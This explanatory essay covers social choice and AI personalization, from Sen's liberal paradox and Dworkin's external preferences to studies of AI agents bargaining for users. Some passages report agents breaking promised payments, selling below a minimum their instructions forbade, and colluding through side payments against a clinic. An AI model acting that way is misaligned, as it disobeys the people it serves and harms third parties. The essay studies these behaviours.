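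### Sen's liberal paradox

The economist Amartya Sen, in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), starts from a common complaint about majority rule. You should be free to have pink walls even if most people would like to see them white, and to sleep on your belly even if a "nosey" majority feels that you must sleep on your back. Sen shows that even a very weak form of this freedom can conflict with the Pareto principle, which holds that one outcome is better than another if everyone prefers it.

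The law professor Howard Chang, in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (2000), goes through Sen's example in detail. Two people, Prude and Lewd, have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes. They rank three outcomes:

| | Prude | Lewd |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it |
| Middle | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Worst | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

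Prude would rather suffer through the book than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would like to read it, but would like Prude's shock even more. Now suppose that each person has the right to decide what they read themselves:

1. "Lewd reads it" is better than "nobody reads it", because the two differ only in what Lewd reads, and Lewd wants to read it.
2. "Nobody reads it" is better than "Prude reads it", because the two differ only in what Prude reads, and Prude doesn't want to read it.
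3. "Prude reads it" is better than "Lewd reads it", because both of them prefer it.

The three steps form a circle, so whichever outcome society chooses, another one is better.

The same thing can happen with two users' settings. Suppose Ana wants her assistant to joke about religion and Ben wants his not to, and each gets 1 from having their own setting right. Each also gets 2 if the other person's assistant behaves as they would like. Ana thinks Ben is too solemn and wants his assistant to tell him the jokes, while Ben wants hers to stop. Their utilities are (Ana's first):

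| | Ben's assistant jokes | Ben's assistant doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's assistant jokes | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Ana's assistant doesn't | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |

Personalization gives each of them the setting they want for themselves, and each gets 1, but both would prefer to swap settings and get 2. If they cared only about their own assistants, personalization would give them both their best outcome. The problem arises because each cares more about the other's assistant than about their own. If the other's setting were worth only 0.5 to each, a swap would make both worse off.

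The philosopher Allan Gibbard's solution is to let people trade their rights. Prude and Lewd could sign a contract in which Prude agrees to read the book and Lewd agrees not to. Sen replies that Lewd could not make sure that Prude read it, and that people who believe in minding their own business might refuse such a deal. Chang sides with Gibbard, because a trade happens only if both people put their wish to meddle above their own right. If one refuses on principle, they no longer both prefer the trade, all things considered, and the conflict with the Pareto principle disappears. The philosopher Robert Nozick would instead let rights first settle the matters they cover and leave only the remaining choices to society.

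A provider could lock both settings, which would enforce Ana and Ben's swap better than Prude and Lewd could enforce theirs. But it couldn't make Ben read the jokes or stop Ana from using another company's chatbot. Trading is also much harder with millions of users, since a believer would need a deal with everyone who likes the jokes.

According to the science blog Mapping Ignorance, the philosopher Hun Chung has proved that rights can conflict with the Pareto principle even when a theory allows for people seeing the same thing differently, as when Ana hears affectionate teasing and Ben hears an insult. Recognizing that people are arguing about different things may therefore not resolve the conflict.

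### Whether preferences about other people should count

In a 1977 book that Chang quotes, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed leaving external preferences, which concern what other people get, out of the calculation and counting only personal preferences, which concern a person's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities. A white applicant who wants a law school to exclude black people has a personal preference if the reason is to improve the applicant's own chances, and an external one if the reason is contempt for them. Similarly, a believer's wish for a respectful assistant is personal, while the wish that nobody's assistant mock the faith is external. Personal preferences can still conflict, as they do when both patients want the last Friday appointment for themselves.

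The main argument against counting external preferences is that doing so undermines equality. In *Is There a Right to Pornography?* (1981), Dworkin imagines a society that tries to satisfy as many preferences as possible and gives everyone's preferences equal weight. Many of its members love a woman called Sarah and want her preferences to count twice. If the society counts this wish like any other, Sarah gets more than an equal share, although the rules officially treat everyone alike. The same method would give Jews less than an equal share in a society with many Nazis.

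The number of users makes this problem worse. Suppose a million users each gain 10 units of utility from irreverent jokes, while 100 million others each lose 0.2 from knowing that such conversations happen. The objectors lose 20 million in total, twice what the people who enjoy the jokes gain, so a provider that maximized average utility would remove the jokes. Counting external preferences at a tenth of their strength would reverse that result, but enough objectors could still outweigh any minority. Chang therefore wants to exclude such preferences completely.

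The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that ignoring external preferences undercounts the people who hold them. He argued that their distress is as real as any other, and that a method that ignores it doesn't treat them as equals. Dworkin replied that discarding a vote cast for Sarah's interests would cheat the voter, who has used up their only vote, whereas someone whose wish for Sarah to do well is ignored still has all their preferences about their own life counted in full.

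Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, who work on the economics of law, would count everything people care about, because a measure that ignores some of it can recommend an outcome that everybody likes less. In the table of settings, for example, a provider that counted only what users want from their own assistants would choose 1 each when 2 each was available. Chang reasonably accepts the point for cases where everyone agrees, but not for those where one side would lose. Ben and Ana may swap if they both want to, but Ben's disapproval alone gives him no claim on her settings.

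Dworkin would also exclude kind external preferences, such as a wish for other people to do well. People could still argue for the interests of others. In the 1960s, many heterosexual people in England campaigned to legalize gay relationships. Dworkin points out that their case rested on justice and would have been just as strong if very few heterosexuals had wanted the reform. Similarly, someone who wants every child's assistant to be safe can point to the children's own interest in safety, which counts however many adults care about it.

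Chang thinks Dworkin goes too far in also excluding personal preferences that come from moral beliefs. On Dworkin's view, an environmentalist's satisfaction in recycling would not count. An assistant should surely give vegetarians recipes without meat, whether they avoid meat for moral reasons or because they dislike the taste.

The entry *Preference* in The Penguin Dictionary of Philosophy notes that critics doubt the two kinds of preference can be clearly separated. Dworkin admits that motives are often mixed. A person who dislikes seeing pornographic posters on the way to the grocer may want pleasant streets but may also despise the people who buy pornography, and nobody can measure how much each motive contributes to the objection. Dworkin would allow restrictions based on mixed motives only if they do no serious damage to the people they restrict. This can permit rules about where shops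 sell pornography, but not a ban on private use. By the same reasoning, a provider could have its AI avoid irreverent jokes until a user asks for them, but would need a better reason to refuse them to everyone.

Dworkin's argument is about what governments may forbid, but a company has more freedom. A provider may decline to write jokes it finds distasteful, much as a publisher may turn down a book, and Ana can look for such jokes elsewhere.

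### Disapproval and harm

Harm to other people gives a different reason to limit personalization. Dworkin writes that if private use of pornography caused violent crime, a government could restrict it without relying on anyone's disapproval. He discusses a 1979 report by a British government committee, which found no persuasive evidence of such an effect. The committee also refused to count people's distress at the mere thought of what others do, because doing so would mean "denying any substantive individual liberty at all".

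One way to tell whether an assistant has harmed someone or only done something they object to is to ask whether the effect would remain if they never learned what the assistant had done. A joke in Ana's private chat affects Ben only if he hears about it and minds. If her assistant helps her write anonymous threats to people at Ben's church, the threats frighten them whether or not they know an AI was involved. If an assistant talks someone out of apologizing to their partner, the partner is worse off even without knowing about the advice.

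Harm is harder to identify when it builds up across many conversations. If millions of assistants told jokes about a small religious minority, contempt for its members might become more common and cost some of them jobs or friends. That would be a serious reason for a common limit, but the case for it would depend on evidence that the jokes had this effect, not on how many people found them offensive. Dworkin warns that the word "harm" is easy to stretch. A definition that covers only injury and financial loss rules out many ordinary laws, such as limits on building in parts of a city, while one that covers any annoyance allows a majority to ban almost anything.

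### One result for several people

A different conflict arises when several people must share one result. A family may have to agree on one holiday, a team on one document, or the members of a group chat on one answer. The proof that separate versions can satisfy everyone depends on the provider being able to supply any combination of versions. In these cases everyone gets the same outcome s, which gives person i utility u_i(s), so changing the outcome for one person changes it for everyone.

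Separate assistants can still draft different proposals. Suppose Ana and Ben are choosing one trip to take together. Ana gets 10 from a beach holiday and 2 from the mountains, while Ben gets the reverse, so either trip averages 6. If Ana's assistant knows that she mainly wants to swim, and Ben's knows that he mainly wants to avoid the heat, they might suggest a mountain lake worth 8 to each of them. Knowing the users well raises the average by 2, but each still gets 2 less than they would from their favorite trip, and a better description of their tastes wouldn't change that.

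Some parts of a shared result can differ for each person. Software can show each member of a team the same launch plan in their own language and at the length they like. But the plan needs one launch date, and if sales wants March and engineering wants June, personalization can't give each department its own date. Sending them copies with different dates would only hide the disagreement until March, when sales would expect a launch and engineering would not.

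### Several principals and one model

Someone or something still has to choose the single result. *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to combine competing demands as a model writes. In a common-agency game, several principals offer incentives to one agent whose behavior they all want to influence, as when manufacturers each pay the same shop to promote their products. In the paper's method, the agent is a language model whose weights stay fixed, and the principals are goals such as helpfulness and harmlessness.

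The model writes one token at a time, and at each step the method considers the 50 likeliest candidates. Each principal j has a score q_j for every candidate and a weight w_j, which the user sets. It offers an incentive y_j for each candidate, which can be anything from zero to w_j × q_j. The model then gives each candidate a probability proportional to

original probability × e^(total incentive/τ),

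where a larger τ keeps the model closer to its original behavior. Each principal tries to maximize the average of w_jq_j − y_j under these probabilities. A larger incentive makes its preferred candidate likelier but leaves the principal with less when the model picks it, so principals hold back.

Suppose a family used this method to choose a holiday. The model initially gives the beach and the mountains equal probability, τ is 1, and both weights are 1. Ana scores the beach at 6, Ben scores the mountains at 3, and each gives the other option 0. If both offered their full scores, the beach would have a probability of 95%, but neither would keep anything. In equilibrium, Ana offers about 2.5 and Ben about 1.6, and the beach has a probability of 71%. The game gives Ben more influence than adding up the scores would.

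Ben could get still more by exaggerating. If he reported a score of 6, both would offer 4, and the mountains' chance would rise from 29% to 50%. He would lose nothing by this, because the incentives are only numbers in a calculation. In their experiments, Chen and colleagues also had the model always write the most likely token, which in this example would turn the beach's 71% chance into a certainty.

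They prove four main things about the method:

- The game has exactly one equilibrium policy, so the same scores and weights can't lead to two different equilibrium results.
- If their algorithm for finding the equilibrium settles down, it does so at a point where no small change would help, to a first approximation.
- Small errors in the scores change the result only slightly, if τ is large enough.
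- If the algorithm settles at the equilibrium, each principal does as well on average, in the long run, as with its best fixed offer.

The third guarantee probably doesn't cover the paper's own experiments. With 50 candidates and two principals, the proof requires τ to be at least about two million times the largest gap between a principal's weighted scores and its incentives, but the experiments set it at 0.1. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that part of this condition is a cautious worst case, so the method may still be stable in practice.

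The guarantees don't cover fairness between people or give them a reason to report honestly. The principals in the experiments were helpfulness, harmlessness and humor, and one user set all the weights. A family that used its members as the principals instead would still have to decide how much weight to give each person.

In those experiments, the method followed the chosen weights more closely than earlier methods did. When it balanced helpfulness against harmlessness, its average weighted score was 0.795, compared with 0.50 to 0.51 for three alternatives. With humor as a third goal, the improvement over one alternative was smaller, from 0.684 to 0.723, and came mostly from trade-offs that involved helpfulness. The underlying models date from 2023, and Chen and colleagues note that the method depends on the quality of the scores. For a family, that means how accurately the scores reflect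 what each member wants.

### Would a second copy help?

A second copy of the good, or a second output from the system, would end a dispute over ordinary scarcity, but it would not end these conflicts.

| Dispute | Second copy or output | Does it end the dispute? |
|---|---|---|
| Two patients want the last Friday appointment | Another appointment | Yes |
| Readers in a group chat want answers of different lengths | A private version for each reader | Yes |
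| Ana and Ben want different holidays | A second trip | Only if they are happy to travel apart |
| Ben objects to the jokes Ana's assistant tells her | Another assistant for Ben | No |

In Sen's example, Prude objects to Lewd reading a novel. There is only one copy, but a second wouldn't resolve the conflict, because Prude doesn't want a copy and would be just as unhappy if Lewd read the second one. Adding a second first place wouldn't resolve a conflict over rankings either, because it would make the original first place worth less.

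A single dispute can also involve both choices that each person can make separately and a decision that binds everyone. Suppose three housemates ask an assistant in their group chat how to split a $300 repair bill. It can send each of them a private explanation, as long or short as that person likes, but it can't tell each of them that only the other two should pay, because the three shares have to add up to $300.

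## When personalization only moves the conflict to users' assistants

Suppose each of the three housemates asks a separate assistant about the repair bill instead of using the group chat. One assistant points out that its user was away when the boiler broke, and another that its user takes the shortest showers. The housemates no longer have a single answer to accept or reject together, so they or their assistants have to argue over how to split the bill.

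The example illustrates a general argument with three premises:

1. The users' interests are rival, so no outcome is best for all of them.
2. When the users shared one policy, that policy determined who got what, perhaps without anyone noticing.
3. After personalization, each assistant pursues its own user's share.

If all three are true, the users' conflict remains, but its outcome now depends on how their assistants deal with each other rather than on the shared policy.

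### What the shared policy had settled

A shared policy can settle a conflict without anyone intending it. Suppose the buyer and seller of a used bike both ask the same chatbot what the bike is worth, and it tells both of them $55. Neither has to accept that price, but it is easy to agree on because both have heard it. Nobody at the provider chose $55 or considered whom it would favor. If the buyer's assistant instead suggests opening at $40 and the seller's suggests asking for $70, the two no longer have a common figure and have to bargain over the price.

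Often, though, a chatbot's training didn't decide which user got what they wanted. If Ana and Ben both ask how to get the last open appointment on Friday, and the model tells both of them to call at eight, the slot goes to whoever gets through first. Patients competed this way before chatbots existed, and assistants that make the calls for them take over the same contest.

This objection limits the argument but doesn't refute it. Personalization still removes something that helped people agree when the model had been giving everyone the same answer. But if people were already competing, it is more useful to compare how assistants and people handle the conflict. Assistants might do better because they can exchange a hundred messages in a minute, or they might do worse, as the agents on the two identical roads did.

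Assistants also don't always push for their users' interests. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a simulated buyer who hoped to get a $1,000 iPhone for $500, but whose agent agreed to pay $900. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent should put its user first, so one with access to someone's bank account shouldn't give the money to charity on its own initiative or accept a bad deal because the other side asked nicely.

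Even if every assistant pushes as hard as it can for its user, someone else may decide the result. If two patients want the same appointment, a clinic that ranks patients by medical need will give it to the sicker one, however well the other's assistant argues, as long as both assistants tell the truth. The conflict moves to the assistants only if whoever controls the resource lets speed, persuasion or money decide who gets it.

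### One appointment settled in three ways

Suppose the Friday appointment is worth 10 to Ana and 6 to Ben. These numbers are the most each would pay for it, which allows for payments between them.

In a lottery, each has an even chance. Ana expects 5 and Ben expects 3, for a total of 8.

If they can bargain at no cost, Ana gets the appointment and pays Ben for giving up his chance. The total is 10, which is 2 more than the lottery gives. If they split the extra 2 equally, Ana pays Ben 4 and keeps 6.

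If they instead compete as in the contest for a prize, with chances in proportion to effort, Ana's spending x and Ben's spending y satisfy

10y/(x + y)² = 1 and 6x/(x + y)² = 1.

The solution is x ≈ 2.34 and y ≈ 1.41. Ana wins 62.5% of the time, so the appointment is worth 6.25 + 2.25 = 8.5 on average. But the two of them spend 3.75 competing for it, which leaves a net value of 4.75.

| Method | Ana nets | Ben nets | Total |
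|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Bargaining at no cost | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Contest | 3.91 | 0.84 | 4.75 |

The contest is slightly more likely than the lottery to give the slot to the person who values it more, yet both people would prefer the lottery. This is not true for all values. If the slot is worth a to Ana and b to Ben, the contest leaves a total of (a² + b² − ab)/(a + b), compared with (a + b)/2 for the lottery. The contest leaves more only if one person values the slot more than about 3.7 times as much as the other. If it were worth 10 to Ana and only 2 to Ben, for example, the contest would leave 7 and the lottery 6. The calculation treats all effort as waste, so it understates the value of contests in which the effort helps a clinic learn who is sicker.

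### When personalization removes, eases or worsens a conflict

Personalization removes a conflict when it creates or finds an outcome that is best for every user at once. Giving users separate versions creates such an outcome when they like answers of different lengths. Ben's assistant could find one by discovering that he would be happier with a free slot on Monday.

Personalization eases a conflict when it improves the outcome but still doesn't give everyone their best option. Suppose Friday is worth 10 to Ana and 6 to Ben, while the free Monday slot is worth 5 to Ben and nothing to Ana. If a coin toss decides who gets Friday and the loser gets Monday, the total averages 10.5. If the assistants know these values and choose the highest total, Ana gets Friday, Ben gets Monday, and the total is 15. Ben would still prefer Friday, and the total would be 16 if both could have it.

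A conflict has merely moved when the possible outcomes and the users' wishes stay the same and only the way people arrive at an outcome changes. The change helps if it raises the total value left after subtracting whatever people used up in reaching the outcome, and hurts if it lowers that total. Replacing the lottery with bargaining raises the total from 8 to 10 if bargaining uses up nothing, but lowers it if bargaining uses up more than 2.

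Replacing the lottery with a contest makes matters worse, lowering the total from 8 to 4.75. If Ana and Ben were already competing for the slot by phone, the total was 4.75 before, and it stays the same if their assistants compete in the same way. The clinic may still be worse off, because its staff will have more calls to answer when calling takes less effort.

### What efficient bargaining requires

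*The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960) gives the classic account of when bargaining reaches the highest total. In one of its examples, a cattle-raiser's animals stray onto a neighboring farm and destroy crops. Coase calls such problems reciprocal, because protecting the farmer would harm the cattle-raiser (excerpt reprinted by Teaching American History). The appointment is also a reciprocal problem, because giving it to either patient denies it to the other.

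According to a legal reference text on FindLaw, Coase's argument requires well-defined rights, bargaining that costs nothing, and the usual assumptions about competitive markets. Under those conditions, people reach the same efficient result whoever holds the right at first. If the clinic assigns the slot to Ana, she keeps it and has 10, while Ben has 0. If the clinic assigns it to Ben, Ana buys it for somewhere between 6 and 10. At a price of 8, she nets 2 and he gets 8. Ana sees the doctor and the total is 10 either way, but at that price each of them is 8 better off when the clinic assigns them the slot.

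When a slot is open to whoever books it first, nobody starts with a right to it, so the assistants must compete for it before they can trade it. If Ben wins, he can sell it to Ana for 8. If Ana wins, she has 10 instead of the 2 she would net by buying it from him. Each therefore has 8 at stake and spends 2 on the contest. Ana always ends up with the appointment, but their combined gain is 10 − 4 = 6. That is better than a contest without resale, which leaves 4.75, but worse than a lottery.

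Resale would also give people who don't need a doctor a reason to book appointments. And Ana may be willing to pay more than Ben because she is richer rather than sicker. A clinic therefore has good reasons to forbid resale, even though allowing it would raise the total in this calculation.

Assistants could make bargaining much easier. Wyse and colleagues mention speculation among economists about a "Coasean Singularity", in which AI agents reduce the costs of making deals so far that people can reach efficient agreements tailored to them. But being able to exchange messages easily doesn't tell an assistant what the other side would accept.

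Suppose Ben holds the slot, which is worth 6 to him, and knows only that it is equally likely to be worth 7 or 10 to Ana. If he asks for 7, she always buys it. If he asks for just under 10, she buys it half the time and he keeps it the other half, so he averages about 8. The higher price is better for him, but half the time it prevents a sale that would have produced a gain of 1. He could ask Ana's assistant what the slot is worth to her, but an assistant negotiating for a low price has a reason to say 7.

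The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that the problem is general. When each side's value is private and neither can be sure that a trade is worthwhile, no voluntary procedure can achieve every worthwhile trade and give both sides a reason to be honest without outside money. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) cites this theorem as context for its finding that even the best AI negotiators miss some deals.

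### Promises that agents don't keep

Bargaining also works badly if people can't rely on the agreement. Ben might give up the slot today for a payment that Ana's assistant has promised to make next week. Wyse and colleagues tested this kind of promise in a board game. Two agents each had to cross a small grid of colored squares, using up a chip of the matching color for each square. One started with red chips and the other with blue, so they often needed each other's help. They could promise to use their own chips for each other's later moves, but nothing forced them to keep those promises.

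Across six models, agents failed to pay for 32% of the moves they had promised to cover, in some cases perhaps because they had run out of chips. The rate was 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 94% for the smaller of two Qwen models. When the agents could first negotiate a contract that software would enforce, their average joint score rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum. On boards where neither agent could finish alone, both finished in 79% of games with a contract and 61% without one.

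Contracts in ordinary language, which another model interpreted at each turn, did worse than no contract on those boards, with both agents finishing in only 46% of games. The agents often cited the contract as a reason to refuse further trades, even though it didn't cover all the help they needed.

Enforcement didn't make the agreements equal. In another version, agents negotiated over points from their final scores. On boards where only one agent could finish alone, just one side was promised any points in 39% of cases. The models were all well behind the leading ones of late 2026, and each played only against itself, so the rate of broken promises may be quite different today.

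### Payments between learning agents

In *Games with Payments between Learning Agents*, Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos (2024) ask when users would want their agents to pay each other. In their model, each user first decides how much their agent will pay every other agent after each possible outcome. The agents then play the same game many times and learn from the results. They are "no-regret" learners, meaning that in the long run, none would have done noticeably better by always taking the same action.

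Such payments could help the two cars that both took the faster road. Each passenger got 3, but splitting up would have given 6 to the one on the faster road and 2 to the one on the beach road. Suppose the first car pays the second slightly more than 1 whenever the second takes the beach road. The second passenger then gets slightly more than 3 there, so the second car learns to take that road, and the first passenger keeps almost 5. The total rises from 6 to its maximum of 8 and both passengers gain, though each would rather be the one who pays, since that passenger ends up with more.

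Kolumbus and colleagues prove that in a game between two users, payments in equilibrium never leave either of them worse off than if nobody paid. A user who was worse off could restore the original game by returning whatever the other agent paid and making no other payments. They also show that in many games, at least one user gains by starting to pay.

Other people don't have this protection. Suppose the clinic auctions a Friday slot every week, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. If Ana and Ben each bid what the slot is worth to them, Ana wins and pays the clinic 6. But Ana's agent could offer Ben's agent a tiny payment each week to bid zero. It could also commit to paying Ben a large penalty if it ever bids anything but 10. Ben's agent then can't win at a profit, so it learns to take the small payment, and Ana gets the slot almost free.

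If the winner instead pays their own bid, Ana's best policy of this kind is to have her agent pay Ben's 3 whenever it bids zero. Applying the formulas of Kolumbus and colleagues to these values gives the following weekly averages:

| | Ana | Ben | Clinic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No payments between agents | 4 | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Winner pays second-highest bid, with payments | almost 10 | almost 0 | 0 | 10 |
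| Winner pays own bid, with payments | 4.9 | 3 | 1.2 | 9.1 |

The last total is lower because Ben wins about 22% of the time. Ana and Ben both do better with payments, mostly at the clinic's expense. Competition law restricts such payments between rival firms. But Kolumbus and colleagues point out that learning agents with access to money might make them whenever doing so served their objectives, and that regulators would have to decide who was accountable.

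### A market in real belongings

In Project Deal, which Anthropic ran in December 2025 and described in April 2026, AI agents bargained over real goods for 69 employees in San Francisco. Claude first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy and at what prices. Each employee had a budget of $100. The agents then posted listings and haggled on the company's messaging platform without consulting the employees again. One agent bought an employee a snowboard identical to one he already owned. The agents made 186 deals from more than 500 listings, worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees met to exchange the goods.

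Those deals came from one of four markets that Anthropic ran at the same time. In that market and one other, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's leading model. In the remaining two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Participants did not know how the markets differed until they had completed a survey about the results.

The stronger model got better prices for its users. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. These differences are sizable because the median price was only $12. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each. Anthropic notes that the price differences may overstate the model's effect if Opus agents found better opportunities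 in the first place.

People with the weaker model didn't seem to notice. On a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), they rated deals made by Opus agents 4.05 on average and deals made by Haiku agents 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Perhaps a few dollars mattered less to them than what they bought. But they could at least compare results from all four markets, whereas a user in an ordinary market would see only one.

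Instructions to bargain hard had no significant effect on whether an item sold, how much it sold for, or how much a buyer paid. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but mainly because they had named higher asking prices in their interviews. Anthropic's later market in books gave a similar result.

A good prompt can still matter. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes an international competition in which participants wrote and refined prompts for agents that then took part in more than 180,000 negotiations. According to MIT Sloan, warm agents did better, and others walked away from a ruthless one. Contestants who can revise a prompt may find instructions that work better than a remark in a short interview.

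The bike's buyer and seller shared an interest in trading but were rivals over the price. Suppose the seller would have accepted $30 and the buyer would have paid $80. At $38, the seller gains $8 and the buyer $42. At $65, the seller gains $35 and the buyer $15. The total gain is $50 either way, and without a deal both would gain nothing. Someone who would never have bothered to advertise an old bike may therefore be better off with a weak assistant than with none. In the survey, 46% of participants said they would pay for such a service.

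This was a friendly market of volunteers from one company, one of whom asked Claude not to haggle because the other traders were coworkers. Assistants that represent strangers, or companies with a lot of money at stake, may bargain harder.

### Why some assistants get better deals

Bergemann and colleagues, a team based mostly at Yale, examined bargaining strategies in 15,000 simulated negotiations. Five models bargained over the same 600 product listings, with each model acting as buyer and as seller against every model, including itself. The seller had a secret minimum price and the buyer a secret maximum. For 400 of the listings, the buyer's maximum was at least the seller's minimum, so a deal could benefit both sides. The table shows how much of that gain each model captured on average when it made a deal:

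| Model | As buyer | As seller |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% | 77.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 49.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 57.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 57.6% |

If Ben were selling Ana the appointment, the price would be about 9.1 with o3 negotiating for him and about 8 with DeepSeek-V3, based on each model's average share as a seller. Sellers had an advantage because they named the first price. o3 opened at about three times its minimum, compared with about twice for the other models, and then made large enough concessions to close the deal.

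o3 bargained hard and still reached agreement most often, in 98.0% of negotiations as a buyer and 95.6% as a seller. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer but reached agreement least often, in 86.4% of cases. An accommodating assistant can therefore be bad for its user without making a deal more likely.

For the other 200 listings, no price could suit both sides, so the right result was no deal. But when GPT-4.1 was selling to o3, it sold below its minimum in 11.5% of these negotiations, even though its instructions explicitly prohibited this. So the assumption that assistants pursue their users' shares holds less well for a weak assistant under pressure.

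All five models date from 2025, so the ranking is out of date, but gaps between stronger and weaker assistants may well persist. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), a study of simulated consumer markets, also found that users of less capable agents lost money to users of stronger ones. According to Stanford HAI, buyers with weaker agents in retail negotiations paid around 2% more than they would have if both sides' agents had been equally capable. Personalization cannot close such a gap if both assistants already represent their users' preferences accurately and one bargains better.

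### What assistants should know about each other's users

An assistant that knows its user well knows the most that user would pay, which is what a seller would most like to find out. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested how such information affects bargaining between agents. They compared coarse information about the other side, such as which goods it prefers, with its exact values. They used ten models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, and told every agent to maximize its own gain. In the main tests, all the agents in a game ran on the same model.

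In one game, two agents exchanged goods. In another, three buyers and three sellers each named a single price at the same time. Software matched the highest bid with the lowest asking price, then the next highest with the next lowest, and completed each trade only if the bid was high enough. The effect of exact information depended on the game and the model:

| Share of possible gains achieved | Coarse information | Exact values |
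|---|---|---|
| Exchange of goods, GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| Exchange of goods, Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| Auction, Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Auction, Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |

In the auctions, the rules still matched buyers and sellers who could have gained from trading, but the buyers offered less than the sellers asked. Suppose Ben values the appointment at 6 and is selling it to Ana, who values it at 10, and each assistant knows both values. Ben's assistant might ask for 9.5, because Ana should accept anything below 10, while Ana's might offer 6.5, because Ben should accept anything above 6. With no second round, they don't trade and miss a gain of 4. When the assistants had exact values, sellers on every model asked for more above their costs, and buyers on all but one model offered less relative to their values.

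When agents exchanged goods, exact values helped Claude Sonnet 5 find better trades. GPT-6 Sol already found good trades with coarse information. Exact values led it to make more counteroffers that gave it a larger share of a smaller total. In markets where the second agent had more room to make such counteroffers, exact values raised that agent's gain by 11.1% of the maximum total and cut the first agent's by 22.5%.

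Agents that agreed more often didn't always reach fairer deals. When a buyer and a seller bargained over one item for up to six messages, Grok 4.7 agents reached a deal 80% of the time with coarse information and every time with exact values. But among the deals they made, the average balance score, where 1 is an equal split, fell from 0.89 with coarse information to 0.17 with exact values. A 95–5 split would score 0.19. The agent that made the first offer usually got the larger share.

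Exact values were more useful in more complicated negotiations. When agents traded ten kinds of goods instead of two, exact values increased the gains of nine of the ten models, because agents had many more possible trades to search through. But real users would rarely be able to state exact values, and their wishes might change during a negotiation.

Erdogan and colleagues also gave the exact values to a mediator, which had to find the highest total that both sides would accept. The mediator came close to the maximum in markets where agents negotiating directly did better with coarse information. A mediator told that the appointment was worth 10 to Ana and 6 to Ben could give it to Ana straight away, but would still have to decide how much she should pay him.

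## What a provider that serves both sides can do

A company that runs both Ana's and Ben's assistants could act as that mediator. It may know both users well enough to estimate what the appointment is worth to each, and it can give both assistants the same instructions. If the assistants would otherwise compete by calling the clinic repeatedly, the company can limit each to one call. That would give Ana and Ben even chances and raise their combined net value from 4.75 to 8, the same as in a lottery. Ana and Ben would find such a limit hard to enforce on their own.

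The company can decide only how its assistants pursue the appointment, because the clinic decides who gets it. The company also has obligations to each patient, and Ana may not want an assistant that holds back for Ben's sake.

### Queues, caps and lotteries

A queue serves people in the order they ask. It is easy to run and check, but it favors whoever asks fastest. If every assistant can send a request within a second of the clinic opening its calendar, the order depends on small differences in software and connections, which are unrelated to anyone's health.

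A cap limits how much each user can take. Suppose a clinic has 12 free slots for ten patients, and the assistants of four patients book three slots each so that those patients can choose later. The other six patients get nothing. With a cap of one slot each, all ten get an appointment and two slots remain. But the cap hurts people with unusual needs, such as a parent with two sick children. In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) suggest caps or priority queues if the agents of well-resourced users keep taking most of the appointments. A priority queue can put the sickest patients first, but only if the provider can find out who they are.

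A lottery gives no advantage to people who are faster or richer, but it also gives none to people with greater need. When people want several different things, the usual lottery is Random Priority, in which they choose in a random order. Universities often assign dormitory rooms this way. Nobody can gain by lying, because each person takes their favorite of what remains when their turn comes.

Since everyone is equally likely to go first, second or last, it seems obvious that nobody could prefer another person's chances to their own. Wikipedia's article on the method said so until recently, and so did ChatGPT in early 2025. Connor, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Random Serial Dictatorship is √2-Envy-Free*, use the method's other name and explain why this is wrong. Here is a version of their example with three patients and three appointments:

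| | Friday | Thursday | Monday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Ben | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| Cara | 10 | 0 | 9 |

Across the six possible orders, Ana gets Friday three times, Thursday once and Monday twice, for an average value of 6.5. Ben gets Thursday in five of the six, and Ana would value his chances at 5 × 9/6 = 7.5. Ben does better because only he puts Thursday first, while Ana and Cara both want Friday most. When Cara takes Friday before Ana can, Ben has usually taken Thursday too, leaving Ana with Monday. Ana can't get Ben's chances by pretending to prefer Thursday, because she would then compete with him for it and her average would fall to about 6.2.

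Connor and colleagues prove that this kind of envy has a limit. Nobody values another person's chances at more than √2 (about 1.41) times their own, however many people take part and whatever they want. Earlier researchers had found cases that come arbitrarily close to this limit.

A short proof of a weaker limit of 2 compares any two orders that are identical except that Ana and Ben swap places. When Ana chooses before Ben, she likes her own result at least as much as his. When Ben chooses before Ana, he has exactly the options she had in the first order, so she can't like his choice more than the one she made there. Ben's two results together are therefore worth at most twice as much to Ana as the better of her own two.

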